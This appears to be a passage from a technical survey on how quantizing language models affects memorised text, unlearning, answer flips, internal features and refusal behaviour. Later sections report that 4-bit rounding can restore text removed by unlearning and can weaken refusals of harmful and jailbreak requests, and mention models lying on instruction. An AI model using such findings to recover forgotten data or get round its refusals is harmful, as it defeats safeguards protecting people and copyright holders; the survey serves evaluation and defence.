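Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, tested how much memorised text survives rounding in three Pythia models. Pythia suits this test because its training data and lists of passages that each model has memorised are public. Sasi gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and had it continue with the most likely token at each step. A passage counted only if the next 32 tokens were all correct.

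Sasi also measured general capability as the perplexity before rounding divided by the perplexity after, using other text from the same corpus. The table gives the share of capability and of memorised passages that each model kept in two 4-bit formats.

| Pythia model | Capability, NF4 | Passages, NF4 | Capability, FP4 | Passages, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 71% | 39% | 58% | 23% |
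| 410 million | 58% | 27% | 43% | 16% |
| 1 billion | 96% | 72% | 91% | 55% |

At 8 bits, all three models kept at least 97% of their memorised passages. Sasi concludes that rounding removes memorised text faster than capability, but leaves too much of that text to protect privacy.

The loss is faster partly because one wrong token makes the whole passage fail, so small errors compound. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting all 32 right is 0.99³², or about 72%. An error rate of 1% per token is enough to explain the loss at one billion parameters. At 410 million, where 27% of the passages survived, the error rate would have to be about 4%.

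Perplexity, by contrast, is an average per token. A capability score of 96% means that, on a geometric average, the model gives each correct token about 4% less probability than before. Over 32 tokens, that reduces the probability of an ordinary passage to about 26% of its earlier value. When both are measured over the same length, ordinary text seems to lose more than memorised text, which is the opposite of what Sasi concluded.

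This comparison isn't quite fair either. A memorised token's probability can drop from 95% to 80% and still leave it as the most likely token, so the model can still reproduce the passage even though the passage has become less probable. A better test would measure the probability of memorised passages and of similar unseen passages at each precision.

Exact matching is also sensitive to very small numerical differences. The lists contain passages that the full-precision models are supposed to reproduce, but in Sasi's tests these models reproduced only 76 to 83% of them.

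Sasi also argues that larger models keep more of what they have memorised. But the NF4 results of 39%, 27% and 72% don't show a steady trend, and each model was tested on its own list of passages. The survival of memorised text is much more closely related to capability than to size.

Across all eight 4-bit results, including one with round-to-nearest for each of the two larger models, the builds that kept more capability almost always kept more memorised passages. The 410-million-parameter model lost the most of both. A good 4-bit build of a much larger model loses little capability, so it would probably keep most of its memorised text too. Tests on models of one billion parameters or fewer cannot confirm this.

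### Why membership inference gives a different answer

Earlier work mostly measured privacy through membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. According to Sasi's review, rounding made these attacks less successful against code models and image classifiers, although compression can also increase leakage to attackers with some kinds of access.

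These results look better for privacy because the attack relies on small differences in loss. Suppose passages from the training data have an average loss of 2.0 and similar unseen passages have 2.1. If rounding shifts the loss of each passage by about 0.2 in either direction, an attacker will find them much harder to tell apart. But the model may still reproduce a memorised passage whose tokens all had a probability of 95% before the same rounding, since each one remains the most likely choice.

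The two measures also cover different examples. A membership test usually averages over many training examples, most of which the model has barely memorised. If the model can recite one example in a thousand, the average reveals almost nothing about that example.

Conversely, rounding can reduce recitation without reducing membership leakage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded a model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. At 4 bits, its score for reciting the articles fell from 58.4 to 34.2, but its membership score stayed at −99.8, where zero means no more leakage than from a model that never saw the articles. Fine-tuning had probably lowered the loss on those articles so far that the difference remained after rounding. Recitation of private or copyrighted text therefore needs a direct test.

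### How rounding can undo unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. A common method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the text to be forgotten. Developers usually add a second term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on other text, because gradient ascent alone tends to ruin the model.

Zhang and colleagues applied this combination to a model trained on the Harry Potter novels and then rounded its weights to 4 bits. The table shows how closely the model's output matches the true text or answer before and after rounding.

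| Model | Reciting the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |

Before rounding, the unlearned model kept 13% of the original's recitation score, about the same as a model that had never trained on the novels. After rounding, it had 89% of the rounded original's score. The average across all methods with a term to protect other knowledge rose from 21% to 83%. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ brought back about as much text as round-to-nearest did.

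Rounding can erase or amplify a small edit to a weight, as it does with small changes to activations. With a bin width of 0.1, a weight that unlearning lowers from 0.23 to 0.21 still rounds to 0.2, so the edit disappears. If the weights lie evenly across their bins, an edit of 0.02 moves one weight in five across a rounding boundary, which changes its rounded value by 0.1. Rounding therefore keeps the average edit the same but concentrates the change in fewer weights.

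Real edits are much smaller than this. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured an average edit of 0.00003 after unlearning in a seven-billion-parameter model. With one scale per weight matrix, 99.94% of the weights had the same 4-bit value in the original and unlearned models. At 8 bits the share was 99.0%, yet Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting produced by the same unlearning method, on the same news articles, survived 8-bit rounding. Changes to one weight in a hundred can be enough to keep text forgotten, so the share of unchanged weights doesn't by itself predict whether the text will return.

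Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They found that unlearning leaves a model in a narrow basin for the forgotten text, so even a small disturbance can push it out. The Harry Potter results fit the lost-edits explanation better. Rounding raised the unlearned model's score on retained material from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the rounded original's 50.5. A disturbance that only pushed the model out of a narrow basin would probably not also repair its other knowledge. Researchers could test this by adding random noise as large as the rounding error to the unlearned weights and checking whether both kinds of knowledge return.

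Rounding doesn't always restore text that a model was trained to forget. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested four ordinary unlearning methods with protective terms on both the novels and the news articles. Rounding to 4 bits didn't raise the recitation score in any of the eight cases. On the news articles, the two gradient-ascent methods had removed so little that there was little to restore. On the novels, however, both had brought the score down to zero, and it stayed at zero after rounding. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) examined 150 unlearned models in NF4 and found that many of them scored lower on recall after rounding. Rounding can cancel the edits that hide a text, but it can also damage the model's memory of that text, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

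### Unlearning that survives 4 bits

A fair test of an unlearning method compares its rounded model with two others: the rounded original and a rounded model that never trained on the text. For the news articles at 4 bits, the scores were:

| 4-bit model | Reciting the articles | Questions about the articles | Questions about retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
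| Never trained on the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Ordinary unlearning | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE, from Zhang and colleagues | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

SURE finds the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten and updates only those, at a high learning rate. The larger edits survive rounding, but they can do the model a lot of harm. After one version of SURE was applied to the novels, the model scored zero on a general trivia test even before rounding.

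Wang and colleagues use a limited form of QAT. When they compute the loss on the text to be forgotten, they round the rows of weights that matter much more for that text than for other text. They also freeze the layers that matter most for retained knowledge. Their 4-bit model remembers about as little of the articles as a model that never saw them, but it scores 7.6 points lower on retained material.

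Abitante and colleagues train adapters, which tolerate a higher learning rate, and merge them into the weights before rounding. With gradient ascent on the novels, the 4-bit model scored almost zero on recitation and on questions about the books. It scored 50.3 on retained material, close to the rounded original's 51.1. Ordinary unlearning also stopped the recitation in their tests, so the adapters' advantage was on the questions and the retained material. On the news articles, the same method still gave a recitation score of 41.7, close to the rounded original's 46.4.

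*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also aims for edits that survive rounding. It concentrates the edits in selected layers and reports that more of them are at least half a bin wide. This measure is useful but imperfect, because an edit that large can still be lost. With bins 0.1 wide, an edit from 0.16 to 0.22 is more than half a bin, but the weight rounds to 0.2 both before and after.

Mishra and Mehreen's method was less successful. It pushes the unlearned model's output scores at least a fixed distance from the original's, which is meant to force weights across bin boundaries. At 4 bits, ordinary unlearning had a recitation score of 24.4 on the news articles, and the ten versions of their method scored between 24.2 and 37.0. The rounded original scored 36.2. Many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a model's output, so a gap between output scores doesn't guarantee that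 any particular weight has moved far enough for the change to survive rounding.

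## How to compare a quantized model with its original

Developers usually check a quantized model by comparing its benchmark accuracy with the original's, but equal scores are weak evidence that the two behave alike. If the original answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, the quantized model would get the same score after losing 60 of those right answers and gaining 60 others.

| | Quantized model right | Quantized model wrong |
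|---|---|---|
| Original right | 690 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 60 | 190 |

A quantized model can have the same accuracy as its original even when 12% of the items have flipped between correct and incorrect. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) proposed flips as a measure of this hidden change. In its tests on language models of that time, six kinds of quantization changed accuracy by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

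Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, measure agreement as the share of questions that both models get right, which is 69% here. They prove that two models with the same accuracy α can have any agreement between 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and α. At 75% accuracy, agreement can be anywhere from 50% to 75%. If it is 50%, half of the questions have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

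Recent models show the same pattern. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) compared four builds of Clef with the BF16 original on 31,275 questions. Clef is a Cloudflare model with 27 billion parameters that picks one option from a list.

| Build | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Net change | Wrong answers that changed to other wrong ones |
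|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 126 | 104 | −22 | 34 |
| FP8 | 241 | 208 | −33 | 71 |
| Q4_K_M | 436 | 430 | −6 | 134 |
| NVFP4 | 762 | 560 | −202 | 180 |

The 4-bit Q4_K_M build is closest to the original in accuracy, but it has almost four times as many flips (answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right) as Q8_0. If each of its 866 flips were equally likely to go either way, the net change would typically be about 29 questions, so its result of −6 is mostly luck. Only NVFP4's loss is too large to be explained by chance.

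Flips also limit how small a loss a test can detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan adapt a standard formula for this limit in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*. With the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real loss), the smallest detectable change in accuracy is at most about 2.8 × √(flip rate / number of questions). For 1,000 questions and a 12% flip rate, that is 3.1 percentage points. A developer who finds no significant difference on such a test can't rule out a loss of two points.

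### Close calls flip first

A model chooses the option with the highest score, and the margin is that option's lead over the runner-up. If rounding changes the margin from m to m + ε, the choice changes when the new margin is negative, which happens when ε is below −m.

If the disturbances follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the chance of a change at margin m is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The chance is 50% for an exact tie, 16% for a margin of σ, 2.3% for 2σ and 0.1% for 3σ.

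*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found that rounding changed about half of the near-tied choices in two language models that fill in several tokens at once: 47% and 51% of choices with a margin below 0.1. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested the formula on reward models, which score answers so that a program can pick the better one. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, at least 89% of the flips had margins below 2σ. With NF4, the share of decisions in that range fell from 24.9% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% in one with 8 billion, which helps explain why decisions flip less often in larger models.

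The bell curve is only an approximation. It predicted too many flips in all 30 cases, but for chat models acting as judges it sometimes predicted too few. In the worst case, 37.6% of decisions flipped, against a predicted 23.6%.

Margins also explain why a quantized model can gain nearly as many right answers as it loses. Models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong, so rounding changes wrong answers more often. When Dutta and colleagues rounded Llama 2 70B to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong answers changed on MMLU, an exam-style test. At those rates, a model with 650 right answers out of 1,000 would lose about 33 of them and change about 46 of its wrong answers. If half of those 46 became right, the model would gain 23 right answers, and its accuracy would fall by only one percentage point.

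A flip rate therefore depends on the test as well as the build. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), the same compression flipped more of a small classification model's decisions on public tests, where 59% of items had margins below 1, than on its own family of tasks, where only 4% did. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found a similar effect in 50 quantized models on tests of social bias, where uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. *QuantiBias* (2026) also uses margins to explain why models kept refusing openly harmful requests while bias in their open-ended writing got worse.

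### Whether rounding shrinks the margins

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which decisions low-bit quantization breaks, and how to predict them*, argue that rounding shrinks margins in a regular way. Their formula is

m′ ≈ c × m + b

where m′ is the margin after rounding and c is usually below 1. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, the fitted shrinkage predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point.

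Multiplying a positive margin by 0.8 leaves it positive, so shrinkage alone can't flip an answer. But a smaller margin is easier for other disturbances to reverse. With σ = 0.3, the chance of a flip is 4.8% at a margin of 0.5 and 9.1% if the margin first shrinks to 0.4.

Other evidence for shrinkage is mixed. *HiFA4* (2026) reports that 4-bit attention narrowed the top answer's lead even on questions that every version answered correctly. Shewale and colleagues also found shrinkage in reward models, but including it didn't help them predict flips on new data. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, c was close to 1, so the margins mostly shifted down and became noisier.

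Noise alone could cause such a downward shift. The margin compares the score of the original's choice with that of the best alternative, and when rounding disturbs the scores of several alternatives, at least one will probably rise. The original model's margin is a good guide to which answers will change. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, given one item that flipped and one that didn't, the flipped item had the smaller margin 72 to 99% of the time, depending on the compression method.

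### What perplexity averages away

Perplexity uses the probability of every token in a text, so it can detect changes too small to alter any answer. But gains can cancel losses here too. If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.4 to 0.2 at one position and rises from 0.2 to 0.4 at another, perplexity stays the same. Dutta and colleagues plotted the change for each token in a Wikipedia dataset and found that the changes looked like symmetric noise.

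The cancellation isn't exact if the noise affects a model's output scores before they become probabilities. Independent noise of variance σ² on each score raises the average loss by about

(σ²/2) × (1 − Σp²)

where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. With σ = 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.005, and perplexity by at most 0.5%. The same noise disturbs the difference between two scores by about 0.14. If a fifth of the questions in a test have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1.1% of all the answers will change.

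Halving the quantization noise cuts the increase in loss to a quarter but only halves the number of changed answers, so counting changed answers is the more sensitive measure when the noise is small. Perplexity also depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the text, so it misses any change in how the model divides the remaining probability among other tokens.

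### Flips that quantization didn't cause

Some answers change even when the weights stay the same. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the model's choice between two answers that score almost equally. Researchers often run the original model in one program and the quantized model in another, which adds differences that don't come from quantization.

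Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these effects on 2,400 questions, using Clef and a smaller version with nine billion parameters. For the quantized builds, the table gives the changes relative to the BF16 version run in the same program. One such program is vLLM, which serves models to many users at once.

| What changed | Answers changed, 9B | Answers changed, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
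| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Different program, BF16 | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Q8_0 in llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| FP8 in vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| Q4_K_M in llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| NVFP4 in vLLM | 139 | 136 |

The 4-bit effects are clearly larger than the noise. Q8_0 produced 21 changes, about as many as the 20 from restarting NVFP4, but it ran in llama.cpp, which gave identical results after a restart, so rounding must have caused them. An 8-bit copy used as a baseline therefore already differs from the original.

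A single repeat may not be enough to measure the noise. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger NVFP4 build a third time, its answers differed from the second run's on 4 questions and from the first run's on 22. They recommend running both models in the same program and restarting the quantized one several times.

A count of flips misses changes in confidence. If the original gives its answer a probability of 95% and the quantized model gives the same answer 55%, no flip is counted, although a small change in the question might now produce a different answer. The count also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, including those would have raised the total by 20 to 40%.

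### Comparing the whole distribution

Divergence measures compare the probabilities that two models give to every option or token. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. It equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q), where p is the original's probability and q is the quantized model's.

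Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the quantized model gives them 40%, 35% and 25%. The top choice is the same, but the total variation distance is 0.20 and the KL divergence is 0.105. KL divergence becomes very large if the quantized model nearly rules out a token that the original considers likely, whereas total variation can't exceed 1.

On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and the flip rate, so the two measures rank models in almost the same order. KL divergence needs no answer key, so developers can measure it on any text.

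*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of measure in 120 runs of five models. Rounding Teuken-7B to the older 4-bit format Q4_0 lowered its accuracy on a test of physical common sense from 68.9% to 68.7%, but flipped 4.84% of its answers. The average total variation distance was 0.56, which seems to mean that more than half of the model's behaviour had changed.

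The distance covers only the first token after each question, while the accuracy test compares the probabilities of complete answers, so a large distance doesn't show that the quantized model prefers different answers. A model could move much of its probability from "The" to "You" as an opening word and still prefer the same answer. Qamar and colleagues also proved that grouping tokens into answers can reduce the distance but never increase it. Divergence is more useful for comparing builds, and they found that Q4_K usually stayed closer to the original than Q4_0 at a similar size.

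An average divergence can also hide a few badly affected inputs. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found that different 3-bit and 4-bit methods tend to do badly on the same texts. Across 50 pairs of methods, the errors had an average correlation of 0.82, so switching to another method may not fix the worst inputs. Developers should therefore check those inputs as well as the average.

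Divergence measures how far the quantized model's predictions are from the original's, so it counts even an improvement as a deviation. Researchers usually measure it by giving both models the same preceding text, which leaves out what happens when each model continues from its own earlier tokens.

### Rounding and the sampling temperature

Rounding can raise a model's entropy outside reinforcement learning too. In *TempQuant*, Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) rounded Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with GPTQ. The quantized model at a temperature of 0.6 had the same average entropy as the original at a temperature of 0.74. Adding random noise of the same size to the original's output scores didn't have this effect, so the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the increase.

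Lowering the quantized model's temperature can make it match the original less closely. At most positions in a text, the two models have the same most likely token and the quantized model only spreads probability more widely, so a lower temperature helps. At a small share of positions, the most likely token changes, and these positions account for most of the divergence. Suppose the original gives two tokens 70% and 20%, the quantized model reverses them, and a third token has 10% in both. Raising the quantized model's temperature from 1 to 2 increases its probability for the original's most likely token from 20% to 28%, while lowering the temperature would reduce it below 20%.

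TempQuant searches for the sampling temperature and the cutoff for unlikely tokens that bring the quantized model's next-token probabilities closest to the original's. For a requested temperature of 0.6, the search gave a temperature of 1.01 and no cutoff. The table gives results for the 3-bit model on the competition-maths test MATH.

| Sampling settings | Accuracy | Accuracy with answers at the length limit counted as wrong | Answers that reached the length limit |
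|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6, usual cutoff | 23.7% | 9.5% | 89.0% |
| Qwen's recipe for quantized models | 33.8% | 26.0% | 67.0% |
| TempQuant | 51.0% | 36.7% | 47.5% |

Much of the improvement probably comes from the model getting stuck repeating itself less often. TempQuant also raised a 3-bit Gemma 4 31B from 70% to 90%, but it didn't help another model that rarely repeated itself. The original Qwen model's accuracy hardly changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. Comparing the quantized model with its original at the same temperature can therefore make the quantized model look less capable than it is.

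Quantization can raise or lower a network's confidence, so developers need to measure the effect for each build. *Precision-Induced Miscalibration*, for example, reports that low-precision arithmetic made networks overconfident.

### Full answers and kinds of mistakes

Small changes add up in long answers, as they did with memorised passages, and one changed token can alter everything after it. But different wording often leads to the same result. Shewale and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem. Quantizing the reward model changed the chosen solution for 15 to 66% of problems, depending on the build, but the final answer for only 3 to 10%. Comparing texts word for word would therefore exaggerate the difference, while comparing only final answers would miss changes in the reasoning.

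Output length and repetition are easy to check. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) found that 2-bit models often wrote much longer reasoning, got stuck in loops or never finished. The extra tokens can cancel the speed gained from using fewer bits.

For agents, it is useful to record the actions they attempt. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that agents tried to use nonexistent tools 1.3 to 2 times as often at 4 bits as at 16, at every stage of the conversations, although their overall scores stayed about the same. The original had also invented almost all of these tools. This fits the margin explanation, since rounding most easily switches a model to an option that was already close to being its first choice.

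Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, looked for changes in how models reason. They had a larger model classify 30,000 worked answers from five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each run at 32 bits, at 16 bits and in NF4. No model lost more than 3.1 points of accuracy on any test.

The clearest change was in LLaMA 3.2-3B, which got about 800 of 2,000 questions wrong at 32 bits and 840 in NF4. The share of wrong answers that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% to 78%. A second model agreed with 81% of the skipped-step labels, so the increase is fairly good evidence that NF4 changed the kinds of mistakes this model made. The share in which one early error carried through otherwise sound reasoning fell from 15.8% to 0.2%, but the second model agreed with none of those labels.

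The same researchers also measured how often a correct answer came with incomplete reasoning. In LLaMA 3.1-8B, this rate fell from 29.9% at 32 bits to 13.8% at 16 bits, and was 13.6% in NF4. Almost all of the change happened before 4-bit rounding, so NF4 can't have caused it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 15.9% to 10.6%, but the change was not significant in the paper's statistical test. With about 2,000 answers at each precision, a fall that large should easily have been significant, so these results need checking before anyone relies on them.

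### Features inside the model

Researchers often study a model's internal workings with sparse autoencoders, small networks that express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. Many of these directions, called features, respond to a recognisable concept. If rounding changes the features, a finding about the original model may not apply to the quantized one.

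*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) compares two models with their quantized versions, using one fixed sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each model. Duan ran the same text through both versions and calculated the correlation between each feature's values before and after quantization. A feature counted as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9.

| Weight precision | Features that survived, Pythia-70M | Features that survived, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
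|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98% | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 bits | 86% | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 bits | 62% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 bits | 38% | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 bits | 15% | 12% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, every Gemma feature that failed the test still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so rounding had distorted these features without destroying them. If the disturbance is independent of the feature, a correlation of 0.9 means the disturbance is about half as large as the feature's normal variation. Strong features survived best, just as wide margins do. Among the quarter of Gemma's features with the highest peaks, 92% survived at 6 bits, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest peaks.

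These survival rates are probably too low for the 4-bit builds people normally use. Duan used round-to-nearest with one scale per output channel, which is coarser than the small groups in NF4 or Q4_K. The apparent improvement in perplexity at 7 bits is also weak evidence that rounding helps, because Gemma's perplexity on Wikipedia text before rounding was 459, or 46 with a longer context, and both are far too high for a working model of its size.

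Singh and Sajjad (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in an earlier paper, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. They found no drastic change inside several models quantized to 8 bits or to NF4, a 4-bit format. For example, dead neurons, whose activations stay at or near zero on every input, made up 23.35% of the first layer of OPT-6.7B at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The number of neurons that mattered most for predictions changed more, falling from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B.

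Both papers can be right, because Singh and Sajjad compared totals and Duan compared individual features. If rounding silences 100 neurons and activates 100 others, the number of dead neurons stays the same, just as accuracy does when a model gains as many correct answers as it loses. Blurred neurons are still active, so they don't add to the number of dead ones either. The difference in rounding methods may explain some of the remaining difference in results.

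A feature found in the original model may not work the same way in a quantized copy, even when perplexity and accuracy match, so researchers need to measure it again in the build they plan to use. They should give both models the same text, because different text can also change the results. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) extracted directions for 20 emotions from stories the models wrote themselves, then compared the pattern of similarities among the emotions at 16 and 8 bits. The two patterns had a correlation of only 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 for Mistral 7B. Each version wrote its own stories, so the low correlations may be due to differences in the text. Duan found that 99% of Gemma's features survived 8-bit rounding when both versions were given identical text.

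A blurred feature may still be good enough for some uses. Suppose a safety monitor raises an alarm when a feature exceeds 5, and the feature usually reaches 8 on dangerous requests. A disturbance of about 1 would rarely stop the alarm at 8, but it often would when the feature only reaches 5.5. Duan didn't test whether the changed features affect monitoring or steering (strengthening or weakening a feature to alter a model's behaviour). A direct test of steering would apply the same change to a feature in both models and compare the effects on their outputs.

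## Whether a quantized chat model still refuses the same requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have tested whether more than a hundred quantized builds still refuse the same ones, and they disagree about whether quantization increases or decreases refusal, and by how much. People who run a 4-bit copy usually assume that it will refuse the same requests as the original.

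### Audits of refusal

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 quantized builds of six models with the originals, or with the most precise copy available. The largest models had about seven billion parameters. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusal rate, in points | Builds rejected |
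|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |

Q4_K_M looks far safer than AWQ or GPTQ here, although one of its six builds still failed the full set of safety checks.

Ordinary quality scores did not reveal the drop in refusals. In nine builds, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, while a measure of how closely the answers matched reference texts fell by less than 2 points or improved. The refusal losses were measured with a direct test, which sometimes showed larger changes than the judge did. For the 3-bit format Q3_K_S, the direct test showed a drop of 13.6 points in one model, but the judge showed no change above 8.2 points in any model.

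Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, examined 66 quantized builds and found that no method was consistently the safest. The table illustrates this with two models, giving the share of their answers to 1,067 difficult questions that a judge model considered safe.

| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
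| 16-bit original | 93.06% | 84.82% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.50% | 83.13% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.25% | 76.38% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.44% | 79.48% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.03% | 77.88% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.25% | 70.10% |

QUIK, which leaves some of the most important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. AQLM and QuIP# round weights in groups instead of one at a time. At 2 bits, AQLM kept Llama about as safe as AWQ did at 4 bits.

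The share of safe answers can fall by more than the share of harmful ones rises. In five linguists' ratings of the Llama answers, the safe share fell from 90.6% for the original model to 78.8% for 2-bit QuIP#. Unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, which accounts for about half of that drop, and nearly all the rest was gibberish or repetition.

In smaller models, 4-bit rounding more often weakened refusal. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. With NF4, a 4-bit format, refusals of harmful requests fell significantly in four models and rose significantly in none. The largest drop was 18.5 points, in SmolLM2-1.7B, but the 8-bit version of that model refused 10.2 points more often than the original.

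### How the measurement can create a change

Many audits count refusals by searching for typical phrases. Suppose a model and its quantized copy both refuse 60% of requests, but the search finds 80% of the original's refusals and only 70% of the copy's because rounding changed the wording. The measured refusal rates would then be 48% for the original and 42% for the copy. If the search had the same error rates on both models, it could understate a real difference but not create a false one.

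Abbas and colleagues found that their refusal detector missed refusals that contained curly apostrophes or came after a long introduction. On a sample chosen to include such cases, it found only a third of the refusals that human annotators had identified, while a corrected version found 80%.

Across all eight models, the corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals with NF4. After adjustment using the human labels, refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The rise was smaller than the drop because some answers neither refused nor provided anything harmful. The adjustment assumes that answers with the same automated labels are equally likely to be harmful at 16 and 4 bits. The annotators labelled too few answers to check this assumption.

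### Truthful answers

Truthfulness holds up fairly well at 4 bits, with some exceptions. In *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), Fu, Long and colleagues asked models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to label statements as true or false. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97.2% of the time at 16 bits, 95.1% with AWQ and 96.8% with GPTQ. One 2-bit build scored 68.5%, and on statements containing "not" it was no better than guessing. The exceptions at 4 bits included Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy on pairs of statements joined by "and" fell from 91.8% to 73.7% with AWQ but rose slightly with GPTQ.

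Losses were small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers fell by about three points in Llama 2 13B at 4 bits and by less than one point in Llama 3.1 8B. Another 2-bit build of Llama 3.1 was almost as truthful as the original and gave informative answers more often (44.2% of the time, compared with 27.5%). A model can score well on truthfulness by avoiding the question, so the truthfulness score should be read alongside the informativeness score.

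Fu and colleagues also told quantized models to lie. The models often gave false answers, although their activations still distinguished true statements from false ones. A model that lies on request is following its instructions, so this result doesn't by itself show that rounding made it less honest.

The scoring method can matter as much as the rounding. Abbas and colleagues found no significant change on multiple-choice TruthfulQA when they compared the probabilities of complete answers. When the models chose a lettered option instead, 10 of 32 tests showed a significant change. The correct answer always came first in the original order, and NF4 changed how strongly the models preferred the first option.

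### A test with 400 jailbreak prompts

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tried to find out why the audits disagree. Rounding a model to 4 bits is one of many ways to disturb its weights by a given amount. Any disturbance that large may make a particular model refuse more, or refuse less. Alternatively, the effect may depend on which weights move up and which move down, so two 4-bit builds of the same model could behave differently.

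The study covers Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each quantized model received the same prompts as its original and always output the most likely next token. A judge model then classified each answer by whether it complied with the request.

An 8-bit copy of each model served as a baseline. These copies predicted text almost as well as the originals, but the judge's label still changed on 3 to 10% of prompts, depending on the model. The changes largely cancelled out, and no model's overall rate changed significantly. A few changed answers therefore don't show that a quantized model has become more or less safe.

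In Kaya's main test, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals), and the 4-bit build complied with 34.8%. Kaya had already seen an effect on 200 other prompts and fixed the prediction before running this test. In a second test, another model, Qwen2.5-3B, complied more often when quantized.

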